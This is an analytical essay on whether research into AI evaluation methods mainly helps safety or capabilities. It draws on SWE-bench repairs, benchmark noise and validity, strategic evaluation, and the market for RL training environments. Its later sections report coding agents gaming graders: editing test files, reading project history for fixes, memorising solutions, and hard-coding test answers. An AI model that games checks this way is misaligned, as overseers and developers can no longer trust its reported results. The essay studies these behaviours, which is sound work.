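# Does research on AI evaluation methods help safety more than it helps capabilities?

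## What evaluation research is and what it means to favour safety

AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems to find out what they can do and how they tend to behave. Much of it uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems. Evaluation methodology research is work on how to design the tasks, what a score means, and how far to trust it. Companies that build AI systems use the results, as do governments, outside auditors, investors, and the researchers and funders whose main worry is that advanced AI could do great harm. Because these groups all draw on the same work, people in AI safety disagree about whether better measurement makes AI safer or mostly helps companies build more capable systems.

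*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI can do the work of AI research. It gave AI agents (language models that act through software tools) six jobs from the making of a new AI system, such as training a model from scratch, training it further by trial and error, and serving it to users quickly. Each agent started with minimal code, had between four and twelve hours, and competed on identical hardware with a system that human engineers had built. The overall index averages the ratio of the agent's result to the human one across the six jobs, so 1 means parity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.25 and matched or beat the human system on every job. The other ten agents averaged 0.60.

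An official could take that result as a warning. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists decisions that depend on how far AI has taken over AI research: what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement, and where to set regulatory thresholds. The warning has limits, because Zhou and colleagues concede that the jobs in their study are smaller than real ones.

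A developer can use the same paper as a list of faults to fix. When training a coding model, several of the weaker agents lost their improvements to rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic. Another agent wrote a program that fed a malformed command back into the conversation, after which the model's provider rejected every later request. *FML-bench* (2026), a similar test with 18 tasks, states in its discussion of broader impacts that its diagnostics can help people build more effective research agents, and that such agents could also make dual-use research easier.

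Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, asked on an AI safety forum who on the safety side needs to know how good models are at machine-learning tasks. He had little use for these results in his own work and could not tell whether legislators were supposed to want them, but someone building an AI to do research clearly would. Tests for bioweapons knowledge did not confuse him in the same way, because in that case the company's commercial interest aligns with the public interest.

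One commenter replied that any restriction on AI needs a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which extra precautions apply. Politicians who expect little from AI might still accept a rule that takes effect only if test results prove them wrong. Another commenter guessed that companies already have plenty of private tests, so a public one mainly informs everyone else. An anonymous user, throwaway 2025, claimed that a lack of benchmarks is not what holds capabilities back, so one more will hardly change the pace, and that someone who wants to work on safety can probably find something more effective to do. Another reply linked to a call for benchmark proposals from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

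### The kinds of work

Steiner asked about one kind of evaluation research, building new task sets. There are at least six other kinds, and they may differ a lot in whom they help.

New task sets vary widely. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) built *RE-Bench* because companies' safety policies name automated AI research as an ability to watch for. It has seven research-engineering problems, and 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them to provide a baseline for the AI scores. About a quarter of those attempts matched or beat the reference solutions, so the problems are hard but feasible. Other task sets look less like exams. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* mentions one that takes real projects from freelancing sites, and a café that an AI agent owns and runs. People grade the freelance projects by hand. When a program decides whether an attempt succeeded,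 the task can also serve as an RL environment, a setting in which developers train models. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, contrasted automated benchmarks with her own team's approach, which was to put a lot of effort into the narrow question of how we would know that a particular model is an existential risk.

Audits and repairs start from an existing test. An auditor may look for wrong answer keys or for a mismatch between a test's name and its content. For example, *Safetywashing* (2024) checks whether common safety benchmarks track general capability. Validity theory covers this kind of mismatch in general.

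Statistical work is about how large a gap between two scores must be to matter. In training a coding model, Opus 5.5 scored 0.533 and the human-built system scored 0.539. Zhou and colleagues compared the two task by task and found that each solved 18 tasks the other missed, so the gap doesn't show that either is better. In building the software that surrounds a coding model, Opus 5.5 led by 0.030. One extra bug fix, worth a fifteenth of the score (about 0.067), accounts for that lead.

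Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools or further training. It greatly affects a model's score. On the *Singularity-Bench* index, GLM 5.3 scored 0.656 in Anthropic's Claude Code program and 0.373 in OpenAI's Codex, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.487 in Claude Code and 0.697 in Codex. A tester who tried only the worse program for either model would have greatly underestimated it. This matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, because they often rest on what the model failed to do. But better elicitation also makes a model more useful to paying customers.

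Some researchers predict how models that haven't been built yet will score by extrapolating from smaller or older ones. A good forecast would give regulators time to prepare and give developers a cheap way to choose between expensive training runs.

Access arrangements determine which outsiders may test a system, how deeply they may test it, and with whom they may share the results. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share some commercially sensitive measurements only with auditors or key officials, and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing totals for the whole industry. Research on these arrangements produces procedures, which give a developer little to train on.

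### When a test measures the wrong thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency that people say it measures. One of the six jobs in *Singularity-Bench* is a good example, although Zhou and colleagues do not present it as a defect.

The task is mid-training, a stage between a model's first broad training and later reinforcement learning. Agents had twelve hours to choose data and train a small language model further. Every resulting model then went through the same five hours of reinforcement learning and was tested on mathematics, coding and science questions. The final score appears to measure how well an agent prepares a model to learn.

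Zhou and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning stage mostly taught the models how to format their answers. The score therefore depended largely on whether a model already answered in the form the graders accept and within the length limit. Three of the models did significantly worse than a control that had skipped mid-training, because they reasoned at length without finishing or never wrote code in the expected form. No model beat chance on the science questions. Opus 5.5, which had deliberately trained its model on the right formats, scored 0.319, against 0.175 for the human recipe.

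The score of 0.319 probably doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is almost twice as good as human researchers at mid-training. It is decent evidence that Opus 5.5 can get a model to finish its answers in a usable form, which is a real engineering skill, and Opus 5.5 found part of the problem through its own checks, without seeing the final questions. But the score is weak evidence that AI can find better ways to teach models science. Because the same score can support one interpretation better than another, it makes more sense to speak of the validity of an interpretation than of a test.

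This also affects the headline index, which averages six ratios with no upper cap. The mid-training ratio is the largest, at 1.82. If Opus 5.5 had only equalled the human recipe on that job, its index would have been 1.11 instead of 1.25, which is still above parity but less dramatic. Better validity would help a minister who might otherwise be misled by the higher figure, and a developer who might otherwise tune a model to raise the mid-training score and end up with an agent that is good at answer formats.

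### Differential progress

The idea that some progress favours safety is older than modern AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that bans are difficult because somebody will probably build any technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For instance, vaccines should come before biological weapons. He considered a development neutral for security if it advances offence and defence equally, with an exception for work by responsible countries.

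Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a principle for research funders and regulators, who would look at a whole portfolio of technologies and try to change their relative timing. This requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives a historical example of why order matters. He says vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, and would then have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

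A way of measuring AI is hardly a technology in the everyday sense. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a forum post about the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in a definition broad enough to include methods and institutional design, and considered the name "differential progress". That term fits better here, where it means progress in safety relative to progress in capabilities.

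Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and argue that researchers should aim to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. Safety-motivated work has a capability externality when it unintentionally contributes to more capable AI. They also observe that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and spur large community efforts. This seems good for safety when a benchmark measures honesty, but a benchmark of AI research ability could create a capability externality by spurring efforts to improve that ability.

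### Three questions that people run together

Evaluation research raises three separate questions: whether it speeds up capabilities at all, whether it helps safety more than it helps capabilities, and whether it lowers risk on balance. People in this debate often answer one and think they have answered another.

Some invented numbers show how the answers come apart. Let *C* be the percentage by which a project speeds up capabilities progress, and *S* the percentage by which it speeds up safety progress. Suppose each extra percent of capabilities progress adds *k* points of risk, and each extra percent of safety progress removes *m* points. Then

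change in risk = *k* × *C* − *m* × *S*

| Project | *C* | *S* | Change in risk if *k* = 0.3, *m* = 0.2 | Change in risk if *k* = 0.2, *m* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| X | 1 | 3 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

Project X lowers risk more than W in both columns, even though X speeds up capabilities and W does not. Project Y helps safety more than capabilities but raises risk in the first column, while Z helps capabilities more than safety but lowers risk in the second. When *C* is above zero, a project lowers risk if *S*/*C* is greater than *k*/*m*, and it counts as differential progress towards safety if *S*/*C* is greater than 1. The two standards agree when *k* equals *m*, which is roughly what Bostrom's remark about neutral developments assumes.

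There are reasons to doubt that they are equal. Chan and colleagues note that laws, retraining and other human responses may not speed up along with AI. If so, a project that speeds up safety and capabilities equally leaves society less time to respond, which raises *k*. Bostrom, by contrast, thought that getting superintelligence early was desirable, despite its dangers, because it could help with other risks. On that view *k* is small and might even be negative. Two people who agree on a benchmark's effects can therefore still disagree about whether to build it.

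Some safety researchers would avoid capability externalities as a rule instead of doing this calculation. Their case has some force, because nobody knows *k* or *m*, researchers like to think well of their own projects, and competition between companies already rewards capability. The objection is that the rule leads researchers to choose W over X, which gives up useful safety work for what may be a very small delay.

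The numbers in all three questions must be counterfactual effects, or differences from what would have happened without the work. Suppose that developers would have built most of project Y's test in-house anyway, so that its real *C* is 1 instead of 4. With *k* at 0.3 and *m* at 0.2, Y now lowers risk by 0.7 points instead of raising it by 0.2. If they would have had an equally good test on the same day, *C* is zero, and the answer to even the first question changes. The commenter who guessed that companies already have plenty of private tests had a similar point in mind. Safety benefits need the same adjustment. If a government institute was about to publish an equivalent test for officials, Y's real *S* might be 1 instead of 5, and with *C* still at 4 the project would raise risk by a full point.

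The safety discount is the easier of the two to estimate, because institutes and academics tend to publish what they build. Companies mostly keep their internal tests private, so outsiders have to infer *C* from how developers behave.

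## How developers use benchmark scores to choose what to build

Developers use test scores mostly to choose between options. Suppose a company has four candidate mixtures of text for training its next model. It trains a small model on each, gives all four models the same tests, keeps the mixture with the best score, and makes four variants of it for the next round. Later it does the same with training settings, and then with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Changing a model repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise a chosen score is called hill-climbing.

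In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from his course on training language models, Lambert estimates that large labs try to raise their scores on about 50 tests while developing a model, then report results on some public tests at the end. He thinks a good internal test is mainly useful for its statistical power, meaning less noise when the lab compares training runs.

A model's benchmark score varies from run to run. When Lambert's team worked on the open model Olmo 3, they evaluated 14 models three times each. The standard deviation between runs was 0.22 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If two training-data mixtures really differ by half a point on GPQA and each is tested once, the worse one will score higher about 40% of the time, and the developer will build the next round on it. Averaging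 several runs helps but takes more compute.

Invalid tasks can bias a developer's choice between models in the same direction every time, whereas noise averages out over repeated runs. For example, an invented test has 500 tasks, of which 350 are sound and 150 reject correct answers unless they copy some arbitrary detail of the original solution. Model A solves 175 of the sound tasks and model B solves 189, so B is better. But A's training data included some of the original solutions, so A passes 30 of the faulty tasks while B passes only 5. A scores 205 in total and B scores 194, so the developer picks A. Rerunning the test would not correct this mistake, but removing the 150 faulty tasks would. Whoever removes them, whatever their motive, makes the developer better at building models.

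### Detecting smaller differences

Better statistics can help developers compare models without changing the tasks. Suppose two models take the same 500 tasks and each solves about half. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If the developer treats the two sets of results as independent samples, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points and must reach about 6.2 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level.

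But the models took the same test, and they mostly find the same tasks hard. If their results on the same tasks have correlation *r*, then

standard error of the difference = √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − *r*) / 500)

When the correlation *r* between the two models' results is 0.7, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 1.7 points, so a gap of 3.4 points is enough to tell them apart. The models both pass or both fail on 425 of the 500 tasks, and only the other 75 help show which is better. If the results were unrelated, the models would disagree on about 250 tasks, and chance would affect the comparison much more. Without pairing, the developer would need about 1,670 tasks for the same precision.

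A safety evaluator can use the same formula. An auditor checking whether a new version of a model is better than the last one at finding software vulnerabilities can now detect a gain about half as large. But pairing needs two sets of answers, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to say whether one model is above a capability threshold. That auditor compares the model with a fixed number, and the standard error stays at 2.2 points. Developers compare models with other models all the time, so they benefit somewhat more. On the other hand, pairing is textbook statistics, and a company that runs 50 internal tests has probably worked it out already, while a small auditing team may not have.

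### Choosing from small runs

A full-size training run is too expensive to repeat for every candidate, so developers test candidates on small models and hope their ranking holds at larger sizes. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often it does. The team, mostly from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, trained 1,050 models, using three random starting points for each combination of 25 text collections and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced better billion-parameter models, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

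Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the 300 pairs right. A developer who relied on these models would get around 60 pairs wrong, but each small model takes only about 2% of the computing power of a large one. Eight methods that fitted a curve through several model sizes did no better for the same computing power.

Small models fail hard questions whichever collection they train on, so counting right answers hardly separates them. Scoring the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer helped, because this probability starts to differ earlier. With scores of this kind, Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80% of the choices on five benchmarks, including MMLU and the coding test HumanEval, with 0.01% of the computing power.

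*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the Allen Institute, examines why some tests are much better for this purpose than others. It defines a test's signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score varies over its last few checkpoints, also relative to the average. Neither measure alone correlated well with how often results from small models identified the right winner, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79.

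They then tried to improve the ratio. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios raised the share of right choices by 2.6 points. They suspected that mislabelled questions were part of the problem, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the worst ratios. MMLU has 57 subjects, so about 7 would overlap by chance, and this is weak evidence at most. They got a bigger gain by replacing pass-or-fail scoring with bits-per-byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the text of the correct answer.

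| Test | Right choices with the usual score | Right choices with bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average score over 30 tests | 77.0% | 83.7% |

These figures come from using models of 150 million parameters to predict the order of billion-parameter ones. On competition mathematics, the usual score predicted that order about as well as a coin toss. The improvement contributes fairly directly to capabilities, but Heineman and colleagues use the same score at both sizes. "Right" in the last column therefore means correctly predicting the larger models' order on bits-per-byte, and a model that assigns the reference answer a high probability can't always produce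 it.

Predicting the score itself, and not only the order, is what someone would need for an early warning. The version that Magnusson and colleagues use has two steps:

loss = *A* / *C*^*α* + *E*

accuracy = *a* / (1 + e^(−*k*(loss − *L*₀))) + *b*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, *C* is the computing power used for training, and the other letters are constants that the researcher fits to small models. The first line describes how loss falls as computing power increases, and the second uses an S-shaped curve to convert loss to accuracy. Heineman and colleagues used models of up to a billion parameters to predict the performance of one with 13 billion. The prediction error was 4.3% on MMLU but 38.6% on school mathematics. Using bits-per-byte reduced these errors to 0.4% and 5.9%, but increased the error on the reading test SQuAD from 7.6% to 27.8%.

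A government that wants to know whether next year's models will be dangerous needs to predict how high they will score, and errors of 38.6% would be a serious problem. A developer choosing between two training data mixtures only needs to predict which one will score higher, and that is easier to get right. So this line of research currently helps developers more. It might help forecasters later, but even a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with leading models.

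### SWE-bench and its repairs

The history of one coding benchmark is a good test of what repairs to a benchmark do. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The AI gets a bug report and the code from before a human fixed it, and has to write its own fix. A program then checks that fix with hidden tests. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and should now pass, and others already passed and should still pass. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

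By August 2024 the top agents solved 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company examined the benchmark more closely because it used it to track autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks. It found that the benchmark underestimated models' abilities. For example, one task was based on a bug report about a library ignoring a certain setting. To pass the hidden test, a model had to produce a warning message with exact wording that the bug report never mentioned.

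OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers checking each task. It dropped any task that at least one of the three considered seriously flawed. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some good ones. OpenAI then picked 500 of the remaining tasks for the Verified set. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original tasks. Easier tasks may explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

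GPT-4o was the same model before and after, so the repaired benchmark measured ability it already had. The gain for developers is less clear. If about 32% of the original 2,294 tasks were sound, the original set had about 727 sound tasks, more than the 500 in the Verified set. A task that every model fails lowers all the scores but doesn't change which model is ahead. So a developer who only wanted to rank two models could have used the original set and paid to run the extra tasks. Someone who needed to know a model's actual ability, such as a safety team watching a threshold, would have underestimated it by a factor of about two. The repair's immediate benefit was therefore probably greater for safety than for capabilities.

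After that, developers routinely reported Verified scores when announcing new models, and aimed to raise them. The top score reached 74.9%, then rose slowly to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting it. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. Epoch AI had been confident that the share of flawed tasks was between 5% and 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

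If no model could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%, which the leading models had nearly reached. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the bug report did not clearly request, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original fixes from memory. As with model A in the invented example, a developer who picks the model with the higher score may be picking the one that has seen more of the answers.

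OpenAI recommended that everyone move to a newer test, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 longer tasks from 41 projects. The solutions average 107 lines across four files. The researchers published 731 tasks, held out 858 so that developers could neither train on them nor tune against them, and took 276 from private code bought from startups. For the public and held-out tasks, they chose code with licences that they expected to keep it out of companies' training data. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startup ones. The startup code may be harder, or models may have trained on less of it.

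OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though the rise is smaller if measured from the 43.6% that Deng and colleagues give as the best score in September 2025. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Human engineers counted 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

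A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks, but by the lower count only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Overly lenient tests can explain at most about 30 of those, because the agents found only about 30 tasks with such tests. On the rest, the model must have met an unstated requirement or succeeded despite a misleading prompt, either by guessing well or because it had seen the fix.

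The scores alone can't show how much of the rise in coding scores these benchmarks caused, because we don't know what would have happened without the benchmarks. Developers would have worked on coding anyway because it sells, so I expect the benchmarks recorded most of the rise rather than caused it.

Repairing the benchmark may still have contributed to progress, since a cheap test with fairer grading lets many groups see which changes to a coding agent work. Any part of the rise in scores that came from memorised fixes was not progress.

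The two later audits helped both sides. They showed safety teams that a score near 80% no longer meant much, and gave developers a reason not to tune models to arbitrary tests. OpenAI notes that flawed evaluations can both misrepresent safety cases and affect research priorities. Developers soon had another target in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which has 20 very long software tasks, of which leading agents solve fewer than 30%. With only 20 tasks, the standard error is about 10 points, so the score is a rough measure of how well agents perform and a poor way to choose between checkpoints.

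### Whether developers are short of tests

This history supports the forum user's claim that a lack of benchmarks is not holding capabilities back. Large companies have dozens of internal tests, and when Verified failed, OpenAI was already building private replacements.

Some people in alignment argue that benchmarks have been a core method of raising capabilities for more than a decade. Their case is stronger for smaller developers and academics, who can't afford 50 good private tests and need a shared one to tell whose ideas work. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, the same model, GPT-4, scored 2.7% with an early piece of agent software and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. OpenAI credits community-led work for this kind of progress, and the public leaderboard let outside groups see which software was ahead.

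Developers also keep using shared tests after the companies that promoted them stop recommending them. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, used SWE-Bench Pro in August, a month after OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The model's developers had to alter the official set-up so that agents couldn't find the answers in the project's change history. Safety organisations help maintain shared tests too. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the organisation ran the benchmark, fixed faults in the shared testing software, and released its version of the dataset. Anyone building a coding agent can use those fixes.

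The claim that developers have enough tests is strongest for the largest companies and for subjects that already have many benchmarks. It is weaker for research on methods, because a better way of scoring can improve all 50 private tests at once. Helping smaller developers probably does little to speed up progress on the leading models, but it lets more groups build capable ones, which is also a risk.

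### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

People in AI safety had a version of this argument over *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 difficult questions across dozens of academic subjects that a safety organisation helped to create. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse found that published literature contradicts about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers. Scale AI, which co-created the exam, put the figure at 18% after its own check. Lambert gives the example of a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, for which the official answer is oganesson. Chemists expect oganesson to be solid and reactive, and it exists only when laboratories make it.

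Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. The exam also favoured questions that leading models got wrong, which raised the share with wrong official answers. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models get 70% of the sound ones right. Out of 100 questions, selecting those that models get wrong keeps 28.5 of the 95 sound ones and nearly all of the 5 bad ones, so the share of errors triples to about 15%. For the same reason, OpenAI's 59.4% figure can't be applied to all 500 tasks in Verified, since the engineers looked only at tasks that a model kept failing.

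Some alignment researchers think that people who care about safety should not work on such tests. They expect somebody else to build a better exam, so they don't claim that the errors protect anyone, but they would prefer to leave that work to people who want more capable models. Others reply that governments and companies make better decisions when they know how close AI is to helping with bioterrorism or automating research, and that developers are unlikely to try to raise their models' scores on a test of malicious use. This argument is weaker for a general science exam, because every company wants its model to be good at science.

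Because 18% of the test's listed answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 82%. An official might conclude that it still falls short of experts, and a developer choosing between two models near that level would be rewarding agreement with wrong answers. Correcting the answers helps both the official and the developer. But FutureHouse builds AI agents for scientific research and had its own reasons to look for errors, which suggests that developers will often find such faults without help from safety funders. FutureHouse also released a vetted subset of the questions, but a company that corrects a test for internal use has less reason to publish the result, so officials may depend more on outside audits than developers do.

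### Specialising in what is tested

A company that expects to be judged on certain kinds of task has a reason to train for them, even if it never sees the questions. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which every task that matters to society has a weight. The evaluator knows some of these tasks, and the developer knows some, possibly more than the evaluator. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, and the developer then picks the model with the highest expected score. Society, however, cares about the model's weighted average score across all the tasks, including those nobody tested.

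If evaluators always use the same published kinds of task, developers have no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator doesn't know every task, no fixed test can guarantee the best model for society. Hiding the individual questions doesn't solve this. The held-out tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, for example, mirror the public ones, so they can reveal memorised answers but give developers little reason to train more broadly.

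The proposed remedy is to hide which kinds of task will come up. In the simplest version the evaluator draws one task at random, and the developer has to spread its effort according to its guess about what the evaluator might ask. Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

4 × *B* × *D*

Here *B* is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. *D* is the distance between the developer's guess and society's weights, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The loss can never exceed *B*, so the bound is informative only when *D* is below a quarter, which means the guarantee is useful only if the developer already has a good idea of what matters.

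A score from one random task is very noisy. Drawing more tasks reduces the noise but reveals more about what the evaluator tests. If the evaluator draws *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds from a list of *N*, the bound becomes 4 × *B* × *kt* / (*kt* + *N*). With a list of 400 tasks, the bound stays informative for 16 rounds at 8 tasks a round, but for only 4 rounds at 32. Greater precision, which helped both the developer and the auditor in the paired comparison, therefore reduces the number of rounds for which the bound is informative.

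An evaluator can recover by finding gaps in a benchmark, such as through incident reports, and adding tasks to fill them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, grouped into eight underlying skills, of which the evaluator knew four. Society's loss kept growing without these corrections, but peaked and then fell when the evaluator made them. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which they say is the default for many benchmarks. The simulated developer is a mathematical optimiser with a fixed budget of skill, so the results describe incentives and aren't evidence of what companies do. Keeping tests private also makes them harder for the public to check.

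The model assumes that society wants a higher score on every task. This is reasonable for honesty, where a company that expects a hidden test has a reason to make its AI more honest. It is more doubtful for skill at AI research, where a broader test would encourage broader skill. It is wrong for knowledge of bioweapons, because the evaluator hopes for a low score.

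## How test tasks and graders become training material

Developers can also train a model directly on test tasks, instead of only using the scores to choose between models. This works because a test for an AI agent has the same parts as a reinforcement learning (RL) environment: a task, a grader that checks whether the model completed it, and a setting, such as a folder of code with tools for editing and running it. During training, the developer uses the grade to adjust the model instead of just reporting it.

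A bug report in the style of SWE-bench can serve both purposes. In a test, a fix that passes the hidden tests raises the model's score. In training, the model might attempt the same bug eight times. Suppose two attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, and six fail and earn 0. A widely used training method called GRPO then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

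If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and a quarter of the model's attempts at a task pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure. Training makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and the steps in the failures less likely, and the developer repeats this over thousands of tasks. Nobody has to show the model a correct fix, so what it learns depends heavily on the grader.

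If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that bug. The same happens if all eight pass. If the model fixes a bug in 2% of its attempts, it has about an 85% chance of failing all eight, and about a 27% chance of failing 64 in a row. Test designers often want tasks that no model can solve yet, because they leave room to measure later progress. A very hard benchmark therefore offers developers little training material when it first appears, and more as models improve.

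Some developers draw training tasks and test tasks from one source. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), a report on training a coding agent, describes a collection of 14,601 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. The team set 100 tasks aside as a test and used the others for training. It first ran all the tasks to see whether they worked and found that 6.9% were invalid, mostly because their starting state failed a check. Checking that tasks work is ordinary evaluation research, and here it improved both the training set and the test.

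### The market for environments

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in early 2026 about how developers buy and use RL environments. The interviewees worked at companies that sell environments, newer AI developers and leading AI developers. Several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000 and said $20,000 was possible but rare. A copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

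An employee of one seller estimated that customers ask for environments for training perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. This is one person's guess, and sellers don't always know what customers do with their products. But it suggests most of the commercial demand for people who can write good tasks and graders comes from training. Another interviewee thought the best people for this work are probably those who have made benchmarks that others use.

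Two founders said that a customer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of training material. Every developer can train on a public benchmark, so it gives no single company much of an advantage, but it could still speed up the whole field.

Investors expect the market for AI training environments to grow. Palazzolo reported in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old seller of environments, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $750 million. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Deeptune, which simulates the work of accountants and customer-support staff, had raised $43 million. The data company Mercor had bought Deeptune by July, according to Riley's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026).

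### Why both sides want sound graders

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. A model might hack the reward by searching for a published solution or finding the fix in a project's later versions. One founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of checking. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power per task during training, so a bad grader on a $200 task can waste far more than the task's price.

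*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests how a bad grader affects training. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several deliberately weakened graders. They also scored every attempt with an exact grader to see when the reward differed from the true result. In every repeat of the experiment, training on one grader that accepted too much led to a lower true score than training on the exact grader, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. A second lenient grader led to even more reward hacking. With graders that looked only at the final outcome, rewards reached a ceiling within a few steps, which left the model almost nothing to learn from.

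How much this matters in practice is less certain. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an experiment on short programs in which leaky tests changed the score on unseen problems by only 0.20 points. Rajan's own audit measures how often graders fail, not how much the failures harm a model. Rajan asked AI models to write fixes that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem, then ran each fix beside the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger Sonnet 5.5 on about 28. These counts include fixes that differ from the correct one only in situations not covered by the bug report. Without those fixes, Sonnet 5.5's count drops to about 11.

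Rajan also checked 873 successful attempts from the data that academics had used to train an open coding model. A language model classified 60 of them (6.9%) as wrong fixes that passed the tests. Other model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no human labelled any cases. One fix handled only the exact input used in the test. Another recognised the test's random numbers and returned answers from a stored table.

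Better graders therefore help developers train more capable models. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a report on another system for training coding agents, shows how often agents cheated in several ways before its developers added defences. Agents read the project's change history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5% and edited the test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. To prevent this, the developers hid the history during each attempt and withheld the tests until grading.

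On the other hand, a sound grader stops training from rewarding cheating. Rajan cites research showing that reward hacking learned in real coding environments can lead to broader misalignment, in which the model also behaves badly in situations unrelated to code. A model that fakes its work to pass tests is a worse product, and it could be much more dangerous if people rely on it to check other AI systems.

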